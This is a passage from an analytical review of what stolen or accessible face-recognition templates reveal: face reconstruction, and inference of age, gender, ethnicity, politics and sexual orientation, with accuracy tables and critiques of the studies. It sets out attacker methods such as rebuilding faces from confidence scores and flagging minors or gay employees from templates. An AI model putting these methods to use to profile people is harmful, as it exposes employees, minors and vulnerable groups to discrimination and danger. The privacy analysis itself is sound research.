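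Someone who can't search directly might rebuild the face and submit it to another face-recognition service. Wenger and colleagues tried this with four inversion methods. They enrolled 5,000 people with Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure and searched for the rebuilt faces. Even with the best method, the services returned the right person among up to five candidates less than 5% of the time. In a separate test, 200 volunteers saw a rebuilt face next to five candidates suggested by the researchers' own recognition networks. With the best method, they picked the right person about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

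Inversion has improved since 2022, and the high acceptance rates that Guo and colleagues report in FaceLinkGen suggest that such searches would now succeed more often. But they compared each generated face with one known person, which is easier than finding that person among thousands.

Inferred traits may also help an attacker find a person's name, which can lead to information that no template contains. Fábián and Gulyás (2020) argue in *De-anonymizing Facial Recognition Embeddings* that an attacker could estimate basic demographic traits from embeddings and use them to look people up on social networks. They tested this only on synthetic populations, where simple models re-identified 6% to 29% of people, depending on population size.

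### Templates from proprietary networks

Most of this evidence comes from open academic networks such as ArcFace and FaceNet, which anyone can download. If an access system uses one of them, a thief with readable templates can run labelled faces through the same network and train a classifier on the resulting embeddings. An outsider who steals templates from a vendor with a secret network has a harder task, because they can't compute embeddings of labelled faces in the same space.

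Published inversion attacks usually assume that the attacker can submit photographs to the system and get templates back, as *LBFTI* and Wenger and colleagues do. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical commercial services return only a confidence score.

Kim and colleagues show that an attacker can rebuild a face from scores alone. Well-trained face networks arrange people in similar ways, so two faces that are close together in one network's space tend to be close in another's. An attacker can therefore use the scores to estimate where an enrolled person would lie in an open network's space, and rebuild a face from that position. With at most 100 scores per person, this produced faces that Rekognition accepted in 92.8% of cases at a confidence threshold of 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

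The attack is still less precise without the system's own network. When Kim and colleagues reran an older version of the attack, the rebuilt faces had an average cosine similarity to the enrolled ones of 0.46 if the attacker had that network and 0.33 if the attacker used a different one. The attack also requires a running service that returns scores, which a thief with only a copied database may not have.

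There seems to be no published test of trait inference on templates from a commercial access system. Howard and colleagues had only the scores from their five products, and they describe the structure of commercial templates as largely unknown. Because the products compute these scores from the templates, the scores show that the templates carry information about gender and race, but not how accurately a classifier could predict either trait for one person. Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* describes template inversion as a mostly theoretical threat so far, but adds that this may be changing.

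Keeping the network secret does not prevent the vendor that built it from inferring traits. The vendor can compute embeddings of as many labelled faces as it likes and train a classifier on them. If it also hosts the gallery, it can apply that classifier to every enrolled employee.

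## How accurately age can be recovered

"Age" can mean several things in a study of face templates. An employee born on 14 June 1984 who enrols on 3 March 2021 has a true age of 36 at enrolment and a birth year of 1984. Her apparent age is how old she looks to other people, say 41. Her age band is the range that contains her true age, such as 30 to 39. A threshold question is only whether she is above or below some limit, such as 18 or 60.

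A classifier learns true or apparent age depending on which its training labels record. Labels that people assign by looking at photographs record apparent age, and even official records may not give true age. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, trained an age estimator on photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. Their labels were declared dates of birth, which some applicants falsify to get a pension early or pass as adults. They also tested a version of the estimator on a public photo collection labelled with both true and apparent age. Its predictions were slightly closer to apparent age (an average error of 4.22 years) than to true age (4.75 years).

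### Yes-or-no labels

Terhörst and colleagues used labels that are either true or false for each photograph. One collection, CelebA, has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities and one age label, "Young". The other, LFW, has about 13,000 photographs of more than 5,000 people and several age labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance level is 50%, on people who were not in the training data. The last two columns count only the half of the predictions with the highest reliability scores from the classifier.

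| Label | Collection | FaceNet | ArcFace | FaceNet, most reliable half | ArcFace, most reliable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | CelebA | 85.5% | 83.6% | 96.4% | 94.5% |
| Senior | LFW | 99.6% | 83.9% | 100.0% | 88.4% |
| Middle-aged | LFW | 88.4% | 74.0% | 95.2% | 82.9% |
| Youth | LFW | 79.9% | 70.5% | 93.1% | 79.8% |
| Child | LFW | 68.8% | 57.5% | 75.8% | 52.4% |

The study's summary lists age among the traits that are easy to predict, which the study defines as a balanced accuracy above 90% on all the photographs. Only the "Senior" age label meets that criterion, and only with FaceNet. The other results are still well above chance, except those for children. Someone who stole the embeddings and kept only the more reliable half of the predictions would be right about "Young" roughly 19 times out of 20.

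The poor result for children may reflect how few children LFW contains rather than a lack of age information in their embeddings. For babies, the classifier did no better than chance on ArcFace embeddings, but it had only 23 photographs to train on and 15 to be tested on. The amount of training data also seems to explain much of the difference between the two networks. ArcFace trailed FaceNet by 2 percentage points on the large CelebA collection and by 9 to 16 points on LFW. Terhörst and colleagues expect ArcFace results to improve with more data, although they think that ArcFace's margin makes trait patterns harder to learn.

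Two features of the labels probably make these results look better than they would for an office gallery:

- The LFW labels come from another program's scores, and Terhörst and colleagues discarded the unclear ones. This removed 52% of all the labels in the collection, leaving mostly faces that are obviously young or obviously old. Many employees are neither.
- In both collections, the labels for youth tend to go together with labels for makeup and jewellery. A classifier may partly have learned to detect lipstick, which would be a poor guide to age in a factory where nobody wears it.

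### Age bands and familiar faces

Kaushik and colleagues report much higher figures for unprotected templates. They computed embeddings with ArcFace and AdaFace, a newer recognition network, from CelebSet, which has about 72,500 photographs of 80 celebrities, and the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 people. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the largest group in the collection.

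| Collection | Trait | ArcFace | AdaFace | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSet | Age band | 87.7% | 90.3% | 59.8% |
| CelebSet | Gender | 98.1% | 96.9% | 52.5% |
| CelebSet | Ethnicity | 98.8% | 96.3% | 79.8% |
| Chicago | Age band | 94.4% | 95.0% | 29.6% |
| Chicago | Gender | 95.3% | 95.0% | 51.4% |
| Chicago | Ethnicity | 92.0% | 91.7% | 33.0% |

These are plain accuracies, so they depend on the size of each age group. CelebSet has four age bands, and the band from 23 to 40 contains 59.8% of the photographs. The youngest band, 3 to 22, and the oldest, 60 to 76, together contain less than 9%. A classifier that got every photograph in those two bands wrong could still reach 91%. The 87.7% for ArcFace therefore doesn't show that a classifier can identify people in either band from their templates.

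Kaushik and colleagues also report the area under the curve. For two groups, this is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of the target group higher than a random non-member. Chance is 0.5, whatever the size of the groups. For age in CelebSet with ArcFace they found 0.88, which suggests that the classifier learned more than always predicting the largest age band.

A more serious problem is that the same people seem to appear in both the training and test data. Kaushik and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by person, and their identification test compares each test embedding with stored embeddings from the training set, which can only work if the same person is in both. CelebSet has about 900 photographs of each of its 80 celebrities, so a classifier could learn to recognise them all and repeat their labels.

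The results fit this explanation. A celebrity's gender and ethnicity labels stay the same in every photograph, and the classifiers got them right 96 to 99% of the time. A celebrity's age band can change over a career, and the classifiers predicted it less accurately. In the Chicago database each person has a single age label, so recognising the person is enough to get the age band right, and the classifiers predicted age about as accurately as gender.

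The Chicago result is also suspiciously good for such narrow age bands, which are 17 to 24, 25 to 27, 28 to 32 and 33 to 56. To place strangers reliably in a three-year band, a program would have to be accurate to about a year, and the best estimators working from photographs are off by about three years. The labels in this database are age ratings, which Kaushik and colleagues rounded to whole years, so the test measures apparent age. Apparent age may be somewhat easier to predict than actual age, but probably not by enough to explain the result.

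The study also gives two different figures for age accuracy after applying one of its protection methods to ArcFace on CelebSet, 85.0% in one place and 66.9% in another, without explaining the difference. The lower figure would be only 7 points better than always answering "23 to 40". Altogether, these results are weak evidence of how well an attacker could predict the age of people outside the training data.

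### The age test in FaceLinkGen

In the appendix to FaceLinkGen, Guo and colleagues tested trait prediction on FairFace, a public collection of faces that crowd workers labelled with an age group, a gender and one of seven race categories. They attached a small classifier, with one hidden layer and a separate output for each trait, to an ArcFace network and trained it on these labels. They then did the same with the networks they had trained to recover ArcFace embeddings from protected templates.

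| Input | Gender | Race | Age group | Mean absolute error, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected photographs | 94.3% | 71.3% | 60.3% | 4.40 years |
| PartialFace templates | 93.5% | 68.6% | 56.6% | 4.92 years |
| MinusFace templates | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 5.28 years |
| DecoyFace templates | 89.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 5.66 years |

FairFace has nine age groups, most of them ten years wide, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. The classifier picked the right group for 60.3% of the unprotected photographs, and when it was wrong, it was usually only one group off. Guo and colleagues measured the error in years between group midpoints, which gave an average of 4.40 years. Correct answers count as zero error, so the wrong answers were off by about 11 years on average.

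This method understates the error in exact years because it counts both a 31-year-old and a 39-year-old as 35. If ages are spread evenly over a ten-year group, the midpoint is off by 2.5 years on average. Adding 2.5 years for the 60.3% of answers that were correct brings the mean error to about 5.9 years. The real figure is probably a little lower, because people near the edge of a group are most likely to be placed in the next one.

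It is also unclear whether Guo and colleagues trained only the small classifier or adjusted the ArcFace network beneath it as well. Someone who has stolen ordinary embeddings can train a classifier on the 512 numbers but can't adjust the network that produced them. If Guo and colleagues did adjust the network, the 60.3% is probably higher than a thief would reach with the same small classifier.

The three rows for protected templates do not have this problem, because the template is the input and an attacker who holds the templates can train every part of the network that reads them. These templates are much larger than an embedding because they keep the layout of an image. The test shows that a service provider could use them to correctly predict the age group of more than half of its customers, even though the schemes are meant to hide their faces.

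The FaceLinkGen test and the linear predictor of Dhar and colleagues, which missed apparent age by about 8 years, together suggest that an attacker can estimate age from an embedding with an average error of perhaps 4 to 8 years. In a workforce spread evenly from 20 to 65, guessing the midpoint of that range for everybody would be off by about 11 years on average. An estimate with an average error of 6 years is therefore informative about most employees, but it cannot distinguish a 34-year-old from a 38-year-old.

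### Estimates from the photograph

A template cannot contain more information about age than the photograph it came from, so the best possible estimate from the photograph limits how accurately age can be recovered from the template. NIST has tested commercial age estimators on photographs since 2014, when the most accurate one had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, reports that the best algorithm submitted by 2024 had an error of 3.08 years. The two figures are comparable because NIST used the same set of about 6.2 million visa photographs both times.

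Newer algorithms do better for some groups. In the February 2026 update, the lowest error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. No single algorithm is best at everything, because the ranking changes with the ages, populations and image resolution that a user cares about (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*).

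Models that anyone can download are usually much worse. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 models on 1,100 photographs from eight public collections. The 22 specialised age estimators were off by 9.88 years on average, and the 12 general-purpose AI models that accept images, which had no special training for the task, were off by 5.65 years. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was off by 4.32 years, and the best specialised model, MiVOLO, by 5.10 years. These results are for models from February 2026, and general-purpose models have improved quickly since. The photographs are also less uniform than NIST's, which explains part of the difference from NIST's figures.

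Athar and colleagues provide the closest link between photo estimators and templates. Their estimator, SwinAge, builds on a face-recognition network trained with the ArcFace loss. They left that network unchanged and trained only the layers that turn its internal numbers into an age, using 1.45 million Aadhaar photographs. The average error was 2.94 years on photographs of people outside the training set. Retraining the recognition network too reduced the error by only 0.03 years, so the original network already computed nearly all the information this estimator needed for age.

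The result doesn't carry over directly to templates, because SwinAge uses numbers from several stages inside the network, while an access system stores only the final vector, which may have lost some of the age information. The network also comes from SwinFace, a model designed for several tasks including age estimation, so recognition training may not fully explain the result. Even so, the study suggests that an attacker with more than a million labelled photographs could improve on Guo and colleagues' 4.40 years.

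### Whose age is easiest to estimate

Average error varies widely between age groups. SwinAge was off by 0.75 years for children up to 5, 2.07 years for people aged 15 to 20 and 3.76 years for people aged 55 to 65. Children's faces change quickly and in similar ways, while older adults of the same age can look very different. An attacker working from templates would probably also find older employees' ages harder to estimate, but may not find children's ages easier, because recognition networks are trained on few children's faces.

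Estimators also tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people. On AgeDB, a public collection of celebrity photographs, SwinAge overestimated the ages of people under 20 by 4.8 years on average and underestimated those of people 60 or over by 3.7 years. On the Aadhaar photographs these errors were smaller, at 0.3 and 2.2 years. An estimator is therefore likely to place a 62-year-old employee in their late fifties.

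In NIST's first round, every algorithm had a larger error for women than for men. Errors also differed greatly by region of birth. NIST measured how often algorithms judged 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, the usual threshold for selling alcohol based on apparent age. Rijo reports that one algorithm did this for 6% of young men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. No comparable breakdown seems to exist for age inferred from templates, but a classifier trained mostly on one population could fail on another in the same way.

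### Finding the minors in a gallery

Suppose a sports club has enrolled 2,000 people in the face-recognition system at its gate, and 100 of them are under 18. Someone with access to the templates tries to find the minors using a classifier that labels 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. The 90% is invented, and is considerably higher than the accuracy Terhörst and colleagues found for "Child" and "Youth" with ArcFace.

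The classifier flags 90 of the 100 minors. It also flags 10% of the 1,900 adults, which is 190 people. Of the 280 people on the list, only 32% are minors:

$$\frac{tm}{tm + f(N-m)} = \frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 1900} = \frac{90}{280} \approx 0.32$$

Here *N* is the number of people enrolled, *m* the number of minors, *t* the share of minors the classifier flags and *f* the share of adults it wrongly flags. The result is low because adults outnumber minors 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among adults produces many false flags.

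The ArcFace result for "Child" was a balanced accuracy of 57.5%, which would make the list almost useless. If the classifier were equally accurate for minors and adults, it would flag about 58 minors and 808 adults. Fewer than 7% of the people on the list would be minors, compared with 5% of all members.

SwinAge, a very good estimator that works from photographs, classified 5.7% of the minors in its test set as adults and 2.4% of the adults as minors. At those rates, it would flag about 94 minors and 45 adults at the club, so about two thirds of the people flagged would be minors. It would do worse in practice, because the test set includes many small children, who are easy to tell from adults, while the club's minors may be mostly 16 and 17. Downloadable estimators make more errors. Most of the specialised models that Ren and colleagues tested classified between 39% and 100% of minors as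 adults.

It is harder to tell whether someone is 60 or over. SwinAge classified 21.4% of people aged 60 or over as younger than 60. An employer who used such a tool on templates to find staff close to retirement would miss at least one in five of them, and probably more.

False flags do little to protect the minors, however. In the example with 90% accuracy, the list shrinks from 2,000 people to 280 and still contains 90 of the 100 minors. Someone looking for the minors could check the names on social media or watch the gate. The 190 adults on the list may be treated as minors without knowing why.

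The holder of the templates can also estimate how many minors there are without knowing who they are. If *F* people are flagged and the error rates are known, then

$$m = \frac{F - fN}{t - f} = \frac{280 - 200}{0.8} = 100$$

The same calculation works for the share of staff over 50. A vendor with galleries from many customers could compare the age structure of their workforces quite accurately, even with a classifier that is often wrong about individuals. This assumes that the classifier's error rates are about the same for these employees as for the people it was tested on, which is a weak assumption because error rates differ by sex and region.

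### Year of birth

If the date of a photograph is known, an estimate of the person's age in it gives a year of birth. Suppose the classifier estimates that the employee from the start of this section is 41 when she enrols in March 2021. That implies she was born between March 1979 and March 1980, so at the end of 2026 an attacker would take her to be 46 or 47, when she is really 42. The error stays at about five years however long the company keeps the template, so an old template reveals a person's current age about as well as a new one.

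The estimated age is the person's age when the picture was taken, which can be much earlier than enrolment. If the security office enrolled her from a badge photograph taken eight years earlier, in 2013, a year of birth calculated from the enrolment date would be eight years too late, before accounting for the classifier's own error.

If the company has enrolled her several times and kept the old templates, an attacker can estimate a year of birth from each and take the average. This reduces the errors that vary from picture to picture, but not those that come from her face. NIST ran six age estimators on one person's daily self-portraits, taken the same way for ten years. Even the steadiest algorithm's estimates had a day-to-day standard deviation of more than two years, Rijo reports, and averaging would remove most of that variation. But all six also overestimated this person's age by around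 five years, which extra photographs would not correct.

### Can age estimators identify people?

If recognition networks reveal age, age estimators might also reveal identity. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested this with 14 models, including several age estimators, some general-purpose image models and, for comparison, an ArcFace network. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which sells one of the age estimators tested.

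For each model, Marshalkin averaged the numbers from its internal layers over the image and compared pairs of photographs by cosine similarity, as an access system would. Marshalkin set the threshold to accept 1% of pairs of different people, which is 100 times the rate NIST's guidelines allow. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs each model wrongly rejected. A model with no information about identity would reject 99%.

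| Model | LFW, everyday photographs | AgeDB-30, photographs 30 years apart | CFP-FP, front and side views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.23% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Sumsub age estimator | 26.8% | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| FairFace age, gender and race model | 57.4% | 98.4% | 82.3% |
| SSR-Net age estimator | 95.0% | 98.1% | 97.1% |

No age estimator came close to ArcFace at recognizing people, and they were practically useless on photographs taken decades apart. On everyday photographs, however, the Sumsub model correctly accepted 73% of the pairs that showed the same person, while a model at chance would accept 1%, so Marshalkin's conclusion that age estimators perform at or near chance is too strong for these photographs. Some of this ability may have nothing to do with age, since Perception Encoder, a general-purpose image model, accepted 79.2% of the same-person pairs, more than any age estimator.

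Marshalkin also tried to extract more identity information by training a small network on top of each frozen model, using identity-labelled photographs. The Sumsub model's error on everyday photographs fell from 27% to 2%, but remained at 67% for the pairs taken decades apart. At the stricter threshold NIST requires, the error on everyday photographs was still 17%. An attacker with such an estimator's internal numbers could therefore sometimes recognise people, but not reliably enough to control entry to a building.

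The leak is therefore mainly from identity to age, as one would expect from how much information each contains. A template that can identify one of 5,000 employees can also contain her age, but knowing her age to the year still leaves about 100 candidates if the staff are spread evenly over 50 years of age.

Whether an age estimator keeps identity information depends on how it is built. Marshalkin acknowledges that an estimator built on top of an unchanged face-recognition network would keep it, but says that no such model is in use. Athar and colleagues designed SwinAge this way for Aadhaar enrolment. Anyone who can read the numbers inside such an estimator can also recognise the person.

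## Gender, ethnicity, appearance and disputed traits

Gender is easier to infer from a template than age, and an attacker with enough training data can infer broad ethnic group almost as well as gender. Templates also contain details of appearance that are of little use for recognition, such as glasses and make-up. Researchers disagree about whether faces reveal politics, sexual orientation or health, and about what it would mean if they did.

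### Which traits were easy to predict

Terhörst and colleagues ran the broadest test of templates, with 113 labels. Forty come from CelebA and 73 from LFW, so traits that both collections cover, such as gender and glasses, count twice. They sorted the labels by balanced accuracy on people outside the training data:

- 39 labels were easily predictable, with more than 90% on all the photographs.
- 35 were predictable, with more than 90% only on the most reliable half of the predictions.
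- 39 were hardly predictable, with less than 90% on both.

The reliability score comes from the *m* = 100 repeated runs on each template. If *x*ᵢ is the probability that run *i* gives to the predicted answer, the reliability is

$$\text{rel}(x) = \frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i - \frac{\alpha}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_i-x_j|$$

with α set to 0.5. The second term is the penalty for disagreement between runs. Two runs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, while two runs that both give 0.8 score 0.40.

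The table shows balanced accuracy on all the photographs for some of the labels.

| Label | CelebA, FaceNet | CelebA, ArcFace | LFW, FaceNet | LFW, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 90.0% |
| Wearing hat | 95.4% | 92.8% | 87.2% | 67.9% |
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% | 98.5% | 75.9% |
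| No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% | 98.1% | 83.9% |
| Heavy make-up | 90.1% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 69.9% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% | 82.7% | 71.6% |

The three classes are based on the FaceNet results. At the same 90% threshold, only 10 labels are easily predictable from ArcFace embeddings, compared with 39 from FaceNet, and all 10 are in CelebA.

Terhörst and colleagues found that the easiest traits to predict were mostly ones a person can change quickly, such as hairstyle, beard, glasses and make-up. They had expected the shape of the face, eyes and nose to be easiest, because face recognition relies on them. They leave the reason for this result to future work, but at least three explanations are plausible.

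Some of these labels partly reflect gender. In CelebA, for example, hardly any men wear lipstick. Suppose half the people in a collection are women, and 80% of the women and none of the men wear lipstick. A classifier that labels every woman as wearing lipstick would identify all the wearers and correctly label 50 of every 60 non-wearers, for a balanced accuracy of about 92%. The real classifiers did about as well, so the lipstick result may reflect little beyond gender. Gender explains the results for glasses and hats less well.

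Vague labels probably lower accuracy too. People agree more often on whether someone is wearing glasses than on whether a face is oval, and a classifier can't consistently predict inconsistent labels.

Someone who wears glasses may wear them in most of their training photographs. As with age, training then puts little pressure on the model to discard that information.

In an access system, these traits together give a rough description of how an employee looked when she enrolled. Most of that description is harmless, but some details are sensitive, such as a headscarf or turban, which can indicate religion. Neither collection labels these, but a classifier that detects hats could probably learn to detect them too.

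### Why a failed prediction proves little

As with age, ArcFace did much worse on LFW than on CelebA. Its balanced accuracy for gender fell from 98.4% on CelebA to 83.9% on LFW. For the LFW labels "White", "Asian" and "Black", it reached 73.6%, 66.2% and 63.2%, while FaceNet reached more than 95% on all three. For "Indian", ArcFace was at chance (50.2%).

The reliability score didn't help either. For "Black", the half of the ArcFace predictions with the highest reliability scores had a balanced accuracy of only 53.6%. The classifier was probably most confident when it answered "no", so that half contained few correct "yes" answers.

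The LFW labels are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Terhörst and colleagues kept only the clear cases. They adjusted each cut-off by hand until at least nine of the ten photographs nearest to it had the right label.

Terhörst and colleagues stress that a trait they class as "hardly predictable" may still be present in the template. They expected better ArcFace results with more data, and later work suggests they were right.

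Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on VGGFace2, a collection with 3.1 million training images, where LFW offers about 9,000. They used four kinds of attacker:

- a linear classifier
- a neural network with four hidden layers
- a vote among nearest neighbours
- a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary between groups

The gender test used IJB-C, and the ethnicity test used RFW, a collection with four ethnic groups. Both tests excluded anyone who shared a name with someone in the training data, 4 people in IJB-C and 552 in RFW, to avoid testing on people seen in training.

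On unaltered ArcFace embeddings, the best attacker reached a balanced accuracy of 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity (chance level 25%). The labels and photographs differ from those in LFW, so the increase isn't all due to training data, but the earlier ArcFace results for ethnicity clearly reflected the classifier more than the embedding.

In a company with 2,500 women and 2,500 men, an attacker with 96.0% balanced accuracy would get the gender of about 200 employees wrong. If the same 5,000 employees were split equally among four ethnic groups, an attacker with 90.0% balanced accuracy would put about 500 of them in the wrong group.

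### What a "correct" prediction means

These accuracies measure how often a classifier reproduces a label, so they depend on which labels exist and who assigned them. Öztürk and colleagues used two genders and four ethnic groups, called African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The classifier has to put an employee with a Nigerian father and a Korean mother into one of the four groups. A Lebanese or Peruvian employee has no obvious group, and both gender labels are wrong for a non-binary employee. An accuracy of 90.0% is therefore of little use for judging how the classifier performs on such employees.

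A label can come from people's own descriptions of themselves, a document, or someone's judgment of a photograph, and these sources often disagree. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used commercial software to label the gender and ethnicity of people in profile pictures. The gender labels matched people's own answers 96% of the time. The ethnicity labels matched a research assistant's for 88% of 27,023 photographs. Because a classifier can match only one of the two ethnicity labels when they differ, its average agreement with the software and the assistant cannot exceed 94%. Neither set of ethnicity labels shows how the people would describe themselves.

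Suppose a transgender woman enrols and the classifier predicts "man". The prediction would count as correct in a study whose annotators labelled her photograph "man", but as an error in a study that used the gender she reported. For her, it is either an insult or a disclosure that she is transgender, which she may not have told her employer.

A wrong prediction of ethnicity can still harm an employee. If a classifier labels a man "Indian" because strangers usually take him for Indian, the label may be wrong about his ancestry but still predict how a prejudiced manager would treat him. He can't correct the label because he doesn't know it exists.

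The same problem is worse for character labels. Terhörst and colleagues count "social traits" among the easily predictable ones, based on an earlier study in which a linear classifier predicted traits such as impulsive, warm and anxious from recognition embeddings. Human raters had assigned those traits by looking at the faces. The study therefore shows that embeddings contain information about how impulsive a person looks to strangers, but it gives no evidence about the person's actual character.

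### Political orientation

Kosinski tested whether political orientation could be predicted from the same kind of vector that an access system stores. The sample was 1,085,795 Facebook and dating-website users in the US, Canada and the UK, with one profile picture per person. A recognition network converted each picture into 2,048 numbers, and Kosinski trained a simple classifier on these to separate self-described liberals from conservatives.

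In the largest sample, US dating-site users, the classifier correctly identified which person was liberal and which was conservative in 72% of pairs. Human judges are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks. The classifier's accuracy was 68% when both people were the same age, gender and ethnicity. Classifiers trained on one sample and tested on another were right in 68% of pairs on average.

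The pair test is easier than the task an employer would face. The classifier only has to pick out the conservative from a pair of one liberal and one conservative, while an employer with one template doesn't know that the person is either. Kosinski left out about half of the dating-site users, who had chosen "centrist", "don't know" or another answer.

People also choose their own profile pictures, so the classifier may detect how liberals and conservatives present themselves. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen, 2023), for example, a network predicted whether male candidates in Danish local elections stood for a left-wing or right-wing party with 65% accuracy, but a map of the image areas it relied on included the shirt collar. Cropping the photos to the face reduced accuracy to 61%, the same as for women. The network also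 classified happier faces as right-wing more often.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, tried to remove such cues. They photographed 591 people at a private US university, most of them students in their early twenties. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed make-up, jewellery and facial hair, pulled back their hair and kept a neutral expression. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the conditions of an enrolment photograph.

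Kosinski and colleagues used five questions to place each person on a liberal–conservative scale, then removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the scores. They predicted the adjusted scores from a 256-number face-recognition embedding, and the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.22. When they applied the same model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians in three countries, its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with whether each politician's party was liberal or conservative.

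Kosinski and colleagues compare their correlation of 0.22 with the one between job interviews and later job performance, which is about 0.20. A correlation of 0.22 is still a weak basis for judging one person. Their model's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than the error from guessing the average score for everyone. If the scores followed a bell curve, the model would pick the more liberal of two random participants about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

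Human raters seemed to do equally well, but their correlation of 0.21 was the highest of several unstable results. A single rater's judgment had a correlation of 0.02. Averaging 11 raters over 145 photographs gave 0.21, and 13 raters over 59 photographs gave 0.02 again.

The controls were also limited. Kosinski and colleagues classified ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, as judged by three assistants, though the results were similar among Caucasian participants alone. Class, region and religion could still explain part of the correlation.

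Even a weak correlation can be useful to someone who holds many templates. Suppose a company uses a model with a correlation of 0.22 to pick the 1,000 most conservative-looking of its 10,000 employees. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 650 of them would be more conservative than the median employee, compared with about 500 in a random selection. A campaign could use such a list to decide who receives an advertisement. The list would be wrong about the other 350 people, and it would not show which people they were.

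Kosinski and colleagues write that their algorithm can't determine what any one person believes, and that even moderately accurate predictions can have a large effect across a population.

### Sexual orientation

The best-known study of a disputed trait is by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018). According to Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, they took features from a network built to identify people and trained a classifier on dating-site photographs of white Americans. The classifier distinguished gay from straight men in 81% of pairs and gay from straight women in 71%. With five photographs per person, the figures were 91% and 83%. Human judges reached 61% for men and 54% for women.

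Wang and Kosinski argued that the result supported a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and face shape. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell disputed this in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* As Leuner summarises their argument, the groups differed in make-up, glasses and facial hair. Taking a selfie from a different angle also changes how large the chin and forehead look. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle distinguished lesbian from straight women in 70% of pairs, almost the same rate as the software.

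Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from dating sites in many countries. The results support parts of both positions:

| Model, one photograph per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 68% | 77% |
| Positions and shapes of facial features only | 62% | 72% |
| Photograph blurred to 5 by 5 pixels | 63% | 72% |

The basic finding held up, although the model now did better on women than on men. Beards, glasses and head angle did not explain the finding either. When Leuner balanced the groups so that equal shares of gay and straight men had beards, the result for men was still 67%, and balancing for glasses gave the same result. No head angle had a correlation above 0.16 with sexual orientation.

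The blurred photographs were enough to reach 63% and 72%, although an image of 25 pixels can't show the shape of a jaw. Leuner suggests that brightness, make-up, lighting or differences in how phones and websites process pictures may explain this. A classifier that uses these cues learns features of dating photographs as much as features of faces.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, see such studies as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. They object that researchers treat a classifier's accuracy as evidence for a theory about its cause. But Kosinski argues in his study of political orientation that the cause matters little for privacy, because people can't consistently hide their expressions or head angle even if they know which ones reveal their politics.

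Kosinski's reply is reasonable when the photographs are the same kind the study used. But the cause matters for templates from a door system, because everyone enrols in front of the same camera, which removes most differences in lighting, angle and image processing. Differences in grooming may remain, since templates carry information about beards, glasses and make-up. None of these studies tested sexual orientation on photographs taken under uniform conditions, so there is little evidence about how well a template would reveal it.

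Even at the published accuracy, the classifier would identify few people correctly. Leuner recounts that *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) pointed out that gay people are a minority, so a classifier needs to be very accurate to be of any use in the general population. The paper also criticised dividing everyone into gay and straight, and suggested a third answer for when the classifier is unsure.

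If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, its 81% accuracy on pairs of one gay and one straight man corresponds to about 73% accuracy within each group. In a company with 1,000 male employees, 50 of them gay, it would flag 37 of the gay men and 254 of the straight men, so only 13% of the men flagged would be gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, all 291 could be in danger. Leuner counted at least eight countries where the penalty can be death.

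### Health

Templates reveal some features related to health. Terhörst and colleagues predicted the CelebA label "Chubby" with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% from FaceNet templates and 83.1% from ArcFace templates. None of their 113 labels is an illness.

Andrews and colleagues describe a study whose researchers claimed to recognise autism, drug addiction and criminality from photographs with 89.5% accuracy. The researchers collected the pictures from the web and did not explain how they decided who was autistic or a criminal, so the classifier may have learned to tell the source websites apart.

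Inferring genetic disorders from faces is better founded. Some disorders, such as Down syndrome, change the face in ways that doctors recognise, and geneticists use face-analysis software to suggest possible diagnoses from photographs. These disorders have a known cause, and doctors can confirm a diagnosis with a genetic test, which no one can do for "criminal" or "conservative". Recognition training is also unlikely to remove information about facial structure, so templates could plausibly carry signs of some of these disorders, but the studies of template leakage discussed here did not test for them.

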